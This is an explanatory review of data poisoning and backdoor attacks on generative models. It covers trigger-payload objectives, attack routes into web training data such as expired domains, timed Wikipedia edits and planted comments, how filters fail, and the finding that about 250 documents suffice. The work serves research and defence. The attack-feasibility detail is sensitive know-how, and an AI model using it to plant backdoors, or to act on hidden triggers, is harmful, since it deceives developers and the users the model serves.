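# Data poisoning and backdoor attacks on generative models since the BUGS workshop at NeurIPS 2023

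## What are data poisoning and backdoors, and what was known by the end of 2023?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker changes existing examples or adds new ones so that the model learns to behave as they want. A backdoor, sometimes called a trojan, is a learned rule that makes the model produce the attacker's chosen behaviour, the payload, only when the input contains a certain feature, the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally.

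Suppose a company trains a language model to advise shoppers. When someone asks for a washing machine for a small flat, the model normally compares a few makes. But an attacker paid by Norvane, a fictional manufacturer, has slipped documents into the training data in which the odd phrase "copper heron" comes just before praise of Norvane's machines. The model learns to recommend Norvane whenever "copper heron" appears in a conversation, whatever the shopper wanted. The attacker could introduce the phrase by hiding it on a shop's web page that the model reads. The phrase is the trigger, and the recommendation is the payload.

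If the attacker had flooded the data with praise of Norvane and left out the phrase, the result would be poisoning without a backdoor. The model would always favour Norvane, and the company would probably notice. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early and influential paper on backdoors in neural networks, contrasts backdoors with a previous attack in which poisoning a tenth of the data made a classifier get a chosen class wrong 99% of the time. Any validation set would expose such a constant failure, whereas a backdoor causes the failure only on occasions that the attacker picks.

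### The attacker's objective

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so as to lower a loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. The attacker wants a low loss on two kinds of data at once:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\,y)\,\in\, D_{\text{clean}}} \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{x\,\in\, D_{\text{trig}}} \ell\big(f_\theta(x \oplus t),\, y^{*}\big)$$

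Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $f_\theta(x)$ for the model's output on the input $x$. $D_{\text{clean}}$ is a set of ordinary examples, each an input $x$ with its proper output $y$, such as a question about washing machines and a balanced answer. $D_{\text{trig}}$ is a set of similar questions into which the attacker inserts the trigger $t$, "copper heron", and $x \oplus t$ is the input with the trigger inserted. The payload $y^{*}$ is the recommendation of Norvane. The loss on a single example is $\ell$. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the desired text, summed over tokens (words or pieces of words), so it is close to zero when the model is almost certain to produce that text. The positive number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the payload relative to ordinary quality.

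An attacker who controls only data doesn't need to implement this formula. The training loss in *BadNets* is a single sum over all the training examples. Once some of those examples carry the trigger and the attacker's label, the sum splits into the two parts above, with $\lambda$ equal to one, and the victim minimizes both by training as usual. The attacker can still vary the number of triggered examples. When Gu and colleagues raised the proportion of these examples, error on triggered images went down and error on clean images went up, as one would expect when the same parameters have to fit both kinds of image.

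The two terms compete less than they seem to, because no input both has and lacks the trigger. A function can satisfy both by checking for the trigger and then choosing its output. Gu and colleagues described this as two parallel networks, one performing the intended task and one detecting the trigger, with a last layer that picks between them. An attacker cannot add a second network when the customer has fixed the architecture, but Gu and colleagues found that one ordinary network could learn to imitate the pair. Some first-layer filters in their digit classifier appeared to respond specifically to the trigger, and three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign detector fired only when the trigger was in the image.

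The formula doesn't cover phrases that only resemble the trigger. A shopper might write "copper kettle" or mention a grey heron. Whether the payload appears then depends on how the model generalises, unless the attacker includes such phrases in the clean set with ordinary answers.

### Who can reach the model, and when

Developers train a language model in stages, and different people supply the data for each. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, much of it from the web, to teach the model to predict the next token. Anyone who can publish or edit a page that a crawler collects can in principle contribute a poisoned document, as can anyone who compiles or hosts the dataset. These outsiders cannot control how the developer cleans the text or what other data the developer includes.

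All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from requests paired with good answers written by employees, contractors, volunteers on open datasets or other models. A poisoned example would pair a shopper's question containing "copper heron" with an answer that favours Norvane. Fewer people can add to or change this data, but there is much less of it, so a single example may have more influence.

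Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each item contains a prompt and two answers, one marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen earlier copy of the model. An annotator could plant the backdoor by marking the Norvane answer as better whenever the phrase appears. Users who press a thumbs-up button also have some influence if the developer trains on their clicks.

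In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and receives a reward for each. The reward may come from a second model trained on human comparisons, or from an automatic check such as a software test. An attacker can therefore tamper with the prompts, the comparisons used to train the reward model, or the automatic check. Neither DPO nor reinforcement learning minimises exactly the sum above, but the attacker still wants ordinary results on ordinary prompts and the payload on triggered ones.

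An attacker with access to a model's trained parameters can add a backdoor without poisoning the victim's data. Developers routinely download other people's checkpoints (saved copies of models) and build on them. An attacker can train a backdoor into a checkpoint, or insert one by editing the parameters directly, and then upload it. Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who could poison the data, change the training settings, and set the parameters directly.

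A malicious prompt is text that a user or a web page feeds to an intact model, such as an instruction to recommend Norvane and disregard everything else. It doesn't change the model, and its effect ends once the text is gone. A backdoor attack can look similar from outside, because its trigger also arrives through the prompt. But the trigger "copper heron" has no special effect on a model that nobody has tampered with, whereas the malicious instruction may work on any model that follows instructions.

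### Measuring a backdoor

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. If the shopping assistant recommends Norvane in answer to 480 of 500 questions that contain "copper heron", the ASR is 96%. Clean accuracy is the model's score on inputs without the trigger, and it is meaningful only when compared with the score of a model trained without the backdoor. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs resembling the trigger, but not containing it, on which the model still behaves normally. If the assistant gives a balanced answer to only 350 of 500 questions that mention copper kettles or grey herons, its near-trigger accuracy is 70%. The trigger is then so imprecise that shoppers will set it off by accident, and the company has a fair chance of finding it.

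An ASR also needs a control, since an assistant without a backdoor might sometimes recommend Norvane because the machines are good. In one of the traffic-sign experiments in *BadNets*, the trigger was a yellow square on the sign and the payload was any wrong class. The backdoored detector classified only 1.3% of the marked signs correctly, but the square also lowered the accuracy of the detector without a backdoor from 90.0% to 82.0%.

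Ordinary benchmarks miss a backdoor because their questions are unlikely to contain its trigger. Suppose the assistant answers 8,500 of 10,000 test questions correctly without the backdoor and 8,497 with it, a difference too small to raise suspicion. None of the questions contains the trigger "copper heron", and if one did, it could change the score by at most 0.01 percentage points. Sampling real traffic hardly helps. If the phrase occurs in one message in ten million, a random sample of 10,000 messages has about a one in a thousand chance of including it.

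Gu and colleagues showed the same thing with a real network. They trained it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to read each digit as the next one up whenever a small bright mark appeared in the corner of the image. The backdoored network gave the attacker's answer on more than 99% of marked images. It misread 0.48% of clean digits, compared with 0.50% for a network without the backdoor, so a customer who had only a clean validation set would have preferred the backdoored network.

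### From image classifiers to generative models

Years before deep learning, researchers attacked spam filters and intrusion detectors through their training data. *BadNets* extended the problem to users who train a network on rented computers or download a trained one. Its best-known demonstration used stickers the size of a Post-it note on road signs. The backdoored detectors mistook 90% to 94% of marked stop signs for speed-limit signs, depending on the sticker. The team also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and in a single photograph the detector labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

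The backdoor was easier to detect than the average accuracy implies. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that a customer could have caught by checking each class separately. When a user downloaded the backdoored American detector and retrained its final layers on Swedish signs, the resulting network classified 61.6% of triggered images correctly, compared with 70.2% for a network retrained the same way from a clean detector. The 25-point drop in the paper's abstract appears only after the attacker multiplies the input weights of the trigger neurons by twenty, which lowers accuracy on triggered images to 45.1%. An attacker can do this only with control of the checkpoint, not by poisoning data alone.

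Attackers next targeted text classifiers, which sort reviews into positive and negative or messages into topics, using a word or phrase as the trigger instead of a sticker. They also learned to make poisoned examples look natural. Anyone who inspects the data can spot a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. *BITE* (Yan, Gupta and Ren, 2023) instead added trigger words to sentences that already belonged to the target class, so the labels were still correct. It chose the words step by step and inserted them through natural-looking edits, and the model learned to link those words with that class. On four datasets, the attack was more effective than the earlier methods it was compared with.

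The payload was still a wrong label, and backdoor attacks were usually defined that way for some time. As late as May 2023, the organisers of a backdoor workshop at ICLR (2023), a large machine-learning conference, described the aim of such attacks as "consistent misclassification". At the same workshop, Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) presented *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, which they described as the first study of backdoors in diffusion models, the image generators that turn noise into a picture step by step. The payload in these models is a whole image, because an image generator doesn't sort its inputs into classes.

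*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed that as few as 100 poisoned examples, added at the stage where a model learns to follow instructions, could give phrases chosen by the attacker a consistently negative slant or make the model produce degenerate output on hundreds of tasks absent from its training. An attacker can aim for any text from a language model, such as an advertisement, a faulty program or a refusal to answer, whereas a digit classifier has only ten possible outputs. This also makes success harder to measure, because there is no single wrong label to count. Somebody has to decide whether a lukewarm mention of Norvane washing machines is a result of the attack or an ordinary opinion.

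### The BUGS workshop

On 15 December 2023 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted a one-day workshop in New Orleans called "Backdoors in Deep Learning: The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly", or BUGS. Doan (2023) announced it as the first edition in the call for papers that August. The organisers were Khoa Doan and Kok-Seng Wong (VinUniversity, Vietnam), Anh Tuan Tran (VinAI Research, Vietnam), Aniruddha Saha and Tom Goldstein (University of Maryland), Yingjie Lao (Clemson), Ang Li (Simular Research), Haripriya Harikumar (Deakin), Eugene Bagdasaryan (Cornell Tech) and Micah Goldblum (New York University). Submissions were limited to six pages and could not have appeared in a peer-reviewed venue before, so much of the work presented was at an early stage.

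On the workshop's page, NeurIPS's *Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2023), the organisers use "the bad" for the familiar threat of third parties who plant backdoors, for gain, in the models or data they supply. "The good" covers protective uses. A dataset's owner can plant a harmless trigger and payload as a watermark, then try the trigger on a competitor's model; if the payload appears, the competitor probably trained on the data. A consumer magazine could hide "copper heron" in its reviews for this purpose. The organisers' main example was "A Watermark for Large Language Models", which had won an award at another conference that year, but its method marks text as a model generates it and plants no trigger in training. They also mentioned trapdoors, which are backdoors that a developer plants as bait. Someone who searches for small input changes that fool the model tends to find the planted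 weakness first, and the developer can watch for it.

*Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors*, by Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, used backdoors to protect privacy. It treated people's names as triggers in the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so that a name produced the same internal representation as the words "a person". The organisers never said what "the ugly" in the workshop's title meant, but their remark that the opacity of neural networks makes backdoor attacks hard to discover and repair fits best.

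The programme shows the field moving beyond image classification. Of the five papers chosen for talks, two attacked diffusion models: *VillanDiffusion*, and *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, which used poisoned data to make a generator breach copyright. Yan and colleagues' virtual prompt injection attacked language models through instruction tuning. Xiang and colleagues' *BadChain* put the backdoor in the prompt itself, using worked examples that teach the model to add a false reasoning step when a question contains the trigger. This does not change the model's parameters, so by the distinction drawn earlier it is a malicious prompt that imitates a backdoor. The only defence among the talks was Verma and colleagues' study of how well backdoors can be removed from CLIP.

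Defences were better represented among the fourteen posters that Doan, Saha and colleagues accepted. In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, Langosco, Alex and colleagues (2023) trained one network to detect backdoors in the parameters of others. *How to remove backdoors in diffusion models?* introduced a defence later known as Elijah. In *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning*, Acharya, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for discrepancies in how an agent's policy evaluates its observations before acting. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked whether poisoned data alone could backdoor a diffusion model, as it could a classifier.

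The poster *On the Limitation of Backdoor Detection Methods* (Pichler et al., 2023) proved that no detector can work against every possible backdoor, except where the data can take only very few different values. The theorem does not rule out methods that assume something about the trigger or the payload, as practical defences do.

Three of the seven invited talks dealt with watermarks or with proving who owns a model or dataset. Text generation received less attention. The poster *Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones* described the effects of poisoning on text generation as "poorly understood", and its attacks succeeded when as little as 1% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. None of the five talks chosen from the submissions covered poisoning during language model pretraining, the only stage where anyone with a website can contribute data.

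## How does poisoned text reach a training set, and can it be filtered out?

An attacker who wants "copper heron" and praise of Norvane in a pretraining dataset needs the text to be on a page when somebody copies that page for training, and then to survive the developer's cleaning. Most early research on poisoning assumed the attacker's examples were already in the data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked how an outsider could get them there.

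### Expired domains and timed edits

Some large datasets are only lists of links. LAION-400M consists of the web addresses and captions of about 400 million images, which users have to download from the original sites. If a site's owner stops paying for its domain name, the name lapses, and whoever buys it next can serve a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues priced the lapsed domains in ten such datasets and found that they could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or the similar COYO-700M for $60 a year. COYO-700M contained images on lapsed domains even on the day of its release, because collecting it had taken almost a year.

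The team bought a few of these domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. To test whether a small share of poisoned images matters, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, about one in 400,000, and trained a model on it to match images with text. The attack succeeded 60% of the time in making the model give a chosen image the label they wanted. They also looked for signs that someone had already poisoned LAION-400M or an older dataset this way, and found none.

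Wikipedia has a different weakness. Developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, because it forbids crawling of the live site. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but a copy made during those minutes keeps it for good. The copying process went through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, in most cases to within about half an hour. They then estimated the share of articles in which a malicious edit would end up in the copy:

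$$A(a) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i \in D} \big(1 - r_i(a)\big)\, s_i(a)$$

Here $D$ is the set of articles, and $a$ is how long before the predicted copying time the edit is made. The probability that an editor reverts the change to article $i$ before it is copied is $r_i(a)$, and $s_i(a)$ is 1 if the edit is made in time to be copied and 0 if it is too late. A larger $a$ makes the edit more likely to be in time but gives editors longer to revert it. With the best value of $a$, the result for English Wikipedia was 6.5%.

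The 6.5% figure is an estimate, made without editing Wikipedia. It rests on cautious assumptions about copying times and allows only one attempt per article, so it is too low for an attacker who keeps trying. But it also ignores account bans and limits on the rate of editing, so Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone would reach 6.5% in practice. Estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Of those Wikipedias, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, mostly because the time needed to copy a small encyclopedia is more predictable.

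Both weaknesses have remedies. The maintainer of a list of links can publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and downloaders can drop every file that no longer matches. Six of the ten datasets adopted this after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers. The check also discards many harmless images, because websites resize and re-encode pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or hold each copy back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. On the English site, editors catch about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day.

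Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which developers draw most pretraining text, has no trusted originals to compare its pages with and no editors to review them, so it can't use either remedy.

### Comments on other people's websites

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a route into Common Crawl that requires no purchase and no knowledge of the crawler's timetable: the comment section. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

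$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{captured})$$

A page is injectable if an outsider can add text to it. Among 181,857 pages from a recent crawl, 3.4% had comments. The team replaced the comments in its saved copies with short questions and answers, 37.5 words long on average, and ran the pages through a common tool that strips menus and other clutter. The tool captured 71.9% of the planted comments. Then came the filters of Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. Rules about length, symbols and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, tests for English passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left. Together the filters kept 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or about 5.5%. The whole chain gives

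$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

so a comment attempted on a random page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training set. To get $n$ documents through, an attacker has to try about $n/p$ pages, where $p$ is that probability. For 250 documents, a number that has sufficed to plant a backdoor in pretraining experiments, this is 250/0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages.

Most of those attempts fail because the page has no comment box. An attacker who skips such pages has to post only 250/(0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300 comments, which is easily done with automated posting. But in a larger count by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments accepted posts without an account. An attacker who avoided registering would therefore have to search more than 800,000 pages to place the same 6,300 comments.

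The team simulated the injection throughout, posting real comments only on its own WordPress installations, with default settings that allow anonymous posting. It did not measure how many comments a spam filter or moderator would have stopped on a live site, so 3.4% may be too high. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl would be more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. However, an attacker would have to try every page in the archive to reach 0.13%, and poisoning 250 documents is a much more plausible aim.

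Real crawls provide some evidence for the later steps. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 564 distinct documents produced by tools that opponents of AI run against crawlers in the Common Crawl archives for the first half of 2026. They also searched part of FineWeb, a widely used pretraining dataset made from Common Crawl. The crawls behind that part had captured 36 pages from a "tarpit", which wastes a crawler's time with an endless maze of generated nonsense, and one of those pages was in the finished dataset. This is consistent with the team's own run of FineWeb's filters, which 3.0% of archived tarpit pages passed. The tool's developer owned the site, so this result doesn't show how often a stranger's comment would get onto a page.

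Graf and colleagues studied advertisements as another possible route for poisoned text, because an advertiser can buy space on thousands of sites whose owners never approve the text. They found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. Common Crawl saves a page before a browser runs any scripts, and 92.9% of the slots were still empty frames at that point. When the team loaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser, 75.9% of the slots held an embedded page from another site, whose text the browser's security rules hide from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% had readable text, but it was Google's own topic links and stray program code, with nothing written by advertisers. The study left out sponsored articles, which might get through, because a publisher has to accept each one.

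Text that passes every filter may still be changed before training, because some developers have a language model rephrase web pages to get cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in documents that had passed all the filters and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters, meant to teach a model to produce gibberish, survived in 1.2% of the documents, and answers that only repeated the question survived in 1.0%. A trigger string attached to harmful answers survived in 6.7%, although the harmful content survived in 70.0%. Claims that one company's product was better than another's survived in 65.3%. For the shopping assistant, rewriting would often delete an odd phrase such as "copper heron" but leave the praise of Norvane in place. That would remove the backdoor, but the model might still favour Norvane whether or not a user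 typed the phrase.

### Rules and quality classifiers

Developers built the usual filters to remove low-quality text, but poisoned text isn't necessarily low-quality. Graf and colleagues found that 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the Dolma 3 filters, compared with 7.2% of the same pages with their natural comments, a difference they did not consider significant. They also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed, and the pass rate hardly changed. The likely reason is that the filters score whole pages. A forty-word comment is a small part of a page, so whether it passes depends mostly on what the site's owner wrote.

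Zhang and colleagues tested filtering when the whole document is bad, using Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers code and prose with deliberate mistakes but no trigger. Three annotators found defects in 66.5% of a sample of its code. The filters that developers used to prepare training data for StarCoder2, a family of programming models, check whether a file looks like a proper program but not whether it works. They still passed 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub.

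Poison Fountain's prose passed FineWeb's filters 13.0% of the time, those of an older dataset called C4 50.8% of the time, and DCLM's only 0.1% of the time. The DCLM figure is weak evidence that its filters can detect poison, because they passed only 0.2% of genuine technical documentation. A single rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, caused most of the removals of Poison Fountain text, and it removed an even larger share of the real documentation. When Zhang and colleagues used DCLM's learned quality classifier alone, it rated 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text as worth keeping, but only 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. They also generated nonsense in the format of a blogger's tarpit, which passed FineWeb's filters 91.9% of the time with full stops and 16.4% without them.

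Poison Fountain has not been shown to affect a trained model, so the team also tested three published attacks that have, including film reviews with a rare trigger word and a backdoor for code completion. Poisoned and clean versions of the same documents passed filtering at rates that differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned version passed more often.

### Rare poison and false alarms

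A developer could instead build a filter that looks for the poison itself. Suppose that 250 of 100 million documents contain the Norvane backdoor, and that a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones (its false-alarm rate). Those rates are much better than most results on language-model data. The filter would catch about 248 of the 250 poisoned documents, but it would also flag about a million clean ones, so only about one flagged document in 4,000 would be poisoned. Nobody can read a million documents to find the 248, so the developer would have to discard everything the filter flagged.

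Losing another 1% of the text to false alarms may be acceptable, since FineWeb's filters already discard more than 90% of the raw crawl, unless the false alarms fall mainly on one valuable kind of text. A worse problem is that the attacker can compensate by supplying more poison. If the filter has recall $r$, a share $1-r$ of the poison gets through, and the attacker can restore the original amount by supplying $1/(1-r)$ times as much. At 99% recall, the attacker would have to supply 25,000 poisoned documents for 250 to survive. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a filter needs near-perfect recall because so little poison is enough.

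Still, a hundredfold increase is a burden for some attackers. Those who plant poison through comments would need about 630,000 of them instead of 6,300, which would be much easier to notice. But the calculation assumes that the filter misses documents at random. An attacker who can run the same filter can find wording that passes and may need hardly any extra poison. Dolma 3 and FineWeb publish their filters, which helps both researchers and attackers.

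### Filters tested on language-model data

Recent tests that report recall and false alarms mostly use fine-tuning data, which is small enough to examine with a large model. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested four guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content, on poisoned records of AI agents at work. When the team planted the poison directly in the records, no guard model caught more than 7.8% of it. GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught the most, but it also flagged 51.8% of the clean records in the same test, because these came from retail customer service and were full of addresses and card numbers.

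AprielGuard did far better on a second set of records, in which web pages had tricked an agent into misbehaving and the records still contained the text that tricked it. It caught 69.3% of these with no false alarms, while two other guard models caught none. It still missed more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned examples, and Boisvert and colleagues had seen their backdoor begin to work with 225.

Other filters look for statistically unusual examples. Wan and colleagues proposed dropping the training examples with the highest loss, because they expected a model to learn its ordinary tasks sooner than the poison. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tried this on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned to make the model refuse certain requests. Dropping the half with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as dropping half at random would. The suggested explanation is that the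 model could already refuse requests, so the poisoned examples did not produce unusually high loss. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors on data that volunteers might contribute, and most configurations found no poisoned examples.

*TraceGuard* (2026) reports much better results on data that pairs images with text. Its mean recall over 19 poisoned datasets was 98.4%, never below 90.0%, with 5.4% false alarms. Three competing filters averaged between 7.4% and 46.9% recall on the same data. A filter for such pairs can check whether the caption fits the picture, which isn't possible with plain text.

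| Filter and data | Recall | False alarms | Poison needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, retail records (Boisvert and colleagues) | 7.8% | 51.8% | 1.1 times |
| AprielGuard, web records poisoned directly (Boisvert and colleagues) | 3.2% | 0.6% | 1.03 times |
| AprielGuard, web records with visible tricks (Boisvert and colleagues) | 69.3% | 0.0% | 3.3 times |
| Dropping the half with the highest loss (*Poison Once, Refuse Forever*) | 48% | about 50% | 1.9 times |
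| Image-text filter (*TraceGuard*) | 98.4% | 5.4% | 63 times |

The last column is $1/(1-r)$, where $r$ is the measured recall. The recall figures come from different attacks and can't be applied to a web crawl, but those for the text filters are far below the 99% in the example.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that even a language-model judge told what to look for failed to filter out poisoned text. They instructed a model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary requests as briefly as possible. They then deleted every answer in which they could detect the target. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as "59°" in reply to a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. Models trained on these answers still named the United Kingdom as their favourite much more often than models trained on clean ones.

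The judge received a full description of the method and the target, but its filtering did not reliably stop the effect, and neither did having another model paraphrase every answer. A classifier trained on labelled examples of the poison identified which of five datasets an answer came from only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The attack still worked against all eleven defences tested, some of which had stopped older attacks in the same study. But in the main experiments every training example came from the attacker, and the strength of the effect depended on the poisoned share of the data, not on the number of poisoned examples. The attack therefore suits someone who supplies a company with a whole fine-tuning dataset far better than a stranger who leaves comments on web pages.

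In October 2026 Anthropic reported a stress test in which training data passed safety screening and still made a model misaligned.

Judges also struggle with plain factual errors. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same written criteria for defects that their human annotators used. On a scale where zero is chance and one is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the humans themselves.

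### Tracing a bad output to its source

Data attribution traces a model's behavior back to the training examples responsible. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but repeating this for every example takes far too much computation. Influence functions instead estimate the change from gradients, the directions in which each example pushes the model's parameters. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six such methods on fine-tuning data in which about 5% of the examples carried a backdoor. Given a triggered output, most of the methods ranked poisoned examples hardly better than chance, with around 5% of their 100 top-ranked examples being poisoned.

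Their own method, RepT, replaces the parameters with the model's internal representation of the text. For each example $z$ it builds a signature $h(z)$ from two parts, the representation at the end of the prompt and the gradient that shows how this representation would have to change to produce the start of the answer. The influence of a training example on a bad output is then the similarity of their signatures:

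$$I(z_{\text{train}}, z_{\text{test}}) = \cos\big(h(z_{\text{train}}),\, h(z_{\text{test}})\big)$$

With this measure, at least 99.7% of the top 250 suspects were poisoned in each of the three models tested. The fixed trigger and payload made this an easy case, because the bad output and the poisoned examples share much of their text. The method also has to start from an output that shows the backdoor. A company could use RepT to find the documents that made its assistant push Norvane after "copper heron", but only after catching the assistant doing it.

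A developer who finds the influential examples still may not know what removing them will do. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting the data. To find out, the developer would have to retrain the model, which is very expensive if it means repeating pretraining.

### Provenance

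Provenance is the record of where a document came from, who could have written it and when. A filter that uses provenance doesn't have to recognise poison. Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text, because their poison is ordinary prose with no unusual format for a filter to detect. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments from pages before any other processing, giving less weight to pages with open forms, and comparing successive copies of a page to see what outsiders have added.

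Removing comments is the most attractive of these options. It would keep out poisoned comments however well the attacker writes, and the developer would lose genuine discussion but no articles. The base-rate problem hardly arises, because the software has to find comment sections, which are common and have recognisable markup, rather than 250 documents in 100 million.

A hash proves that a file hasn't changed since it was indexed, and a record of origin shows which site it came from, but neither proves that the author was honest, so they don't protect against pages that the attacker owns. Carlini and colleagues considered trusting only what appears on many separate websites, which would force the attacker to poison many of them. Lists of known bad documents fail against Poison Fountain, which writes new text for every request, so Zhang and colleagues propose excluding the addresses that its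 supporters post on public forums. This would not catch an attacker paid by Norvane, who would not post his addresses publicly.

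## How many poisoned documents does a backdoor need?

Researchers studying pretraining poisoning used to assume the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as the 0.1% that Yiming Zhang and colleagues assumed in 2024. If attackers need a fixed share, larger models are harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. Under a common rule called Chinchilla-optimal training, developers use 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 600 million parameters then gets 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion gets 260 billion, so the attacker would need over twenty times as much poison for the larger model.

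Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* and found it wrong, at least for a simple backdoor.

### 250 documents at every size

The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size got the Chinchilla-optimal amount of clean text, and the team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. It added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data for each of these eight set-ups, and ran every combination with three random seeds.

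The payload was gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a short trigger string and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this payload partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions. Their measure was perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

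Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $p$ is the probability of each token $w_i$ given the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The team had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexities. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled.

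The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, where the increase in perplexity was above 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. The table compares this with the old assumption of 0.1%.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the data | Documents needed for 0.1% |
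|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

The effect varied somewhat with model size. Anthropic, which took part in the study, published training curves with its summary. In those curves, the smallest model learned the backdoor last and most weakly from 250 documents. Its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest models. With 500 documents, the curves for all four models were nearly the same.

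The exact minimum is unknown because the team didn't test any number of poisoned documents between 100 and 250. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began producing gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so their minimum may be only a little over 100.

A document count is also imprecise because length varies. The web comments that Graf and colleagues planted were far shorter than these documents, so 250 such comments might not plant the same backdoor. Conversely, Anthropic notes that an attacker who is sure of getting a single page into the data could make that page longer.

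### Why clean data dilutes the poison so little

Clean text hardly interferes with learning the backdoor, because it never contains the trigger. Souly and colleagues also suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data to learn it. At each step, the optimiser averages the changes computed from a batch of examples and adjusts the parameters once. So 500 poisoned examples in the same batch contribute to a single adjustment, while the same examples spread over 500 batches contribute to 500 adjustments, each of which builds on the last.

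The evidence comes from Pythia, an open family of models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The team resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, the ASR depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on the rate. But as the share of poison in each poisoned batch rose from 10% to 50%, the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor. In another test, the model trained on batches made up entirely of poison and reached a high ASR after four steps. At 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than 250, although the payload was different.

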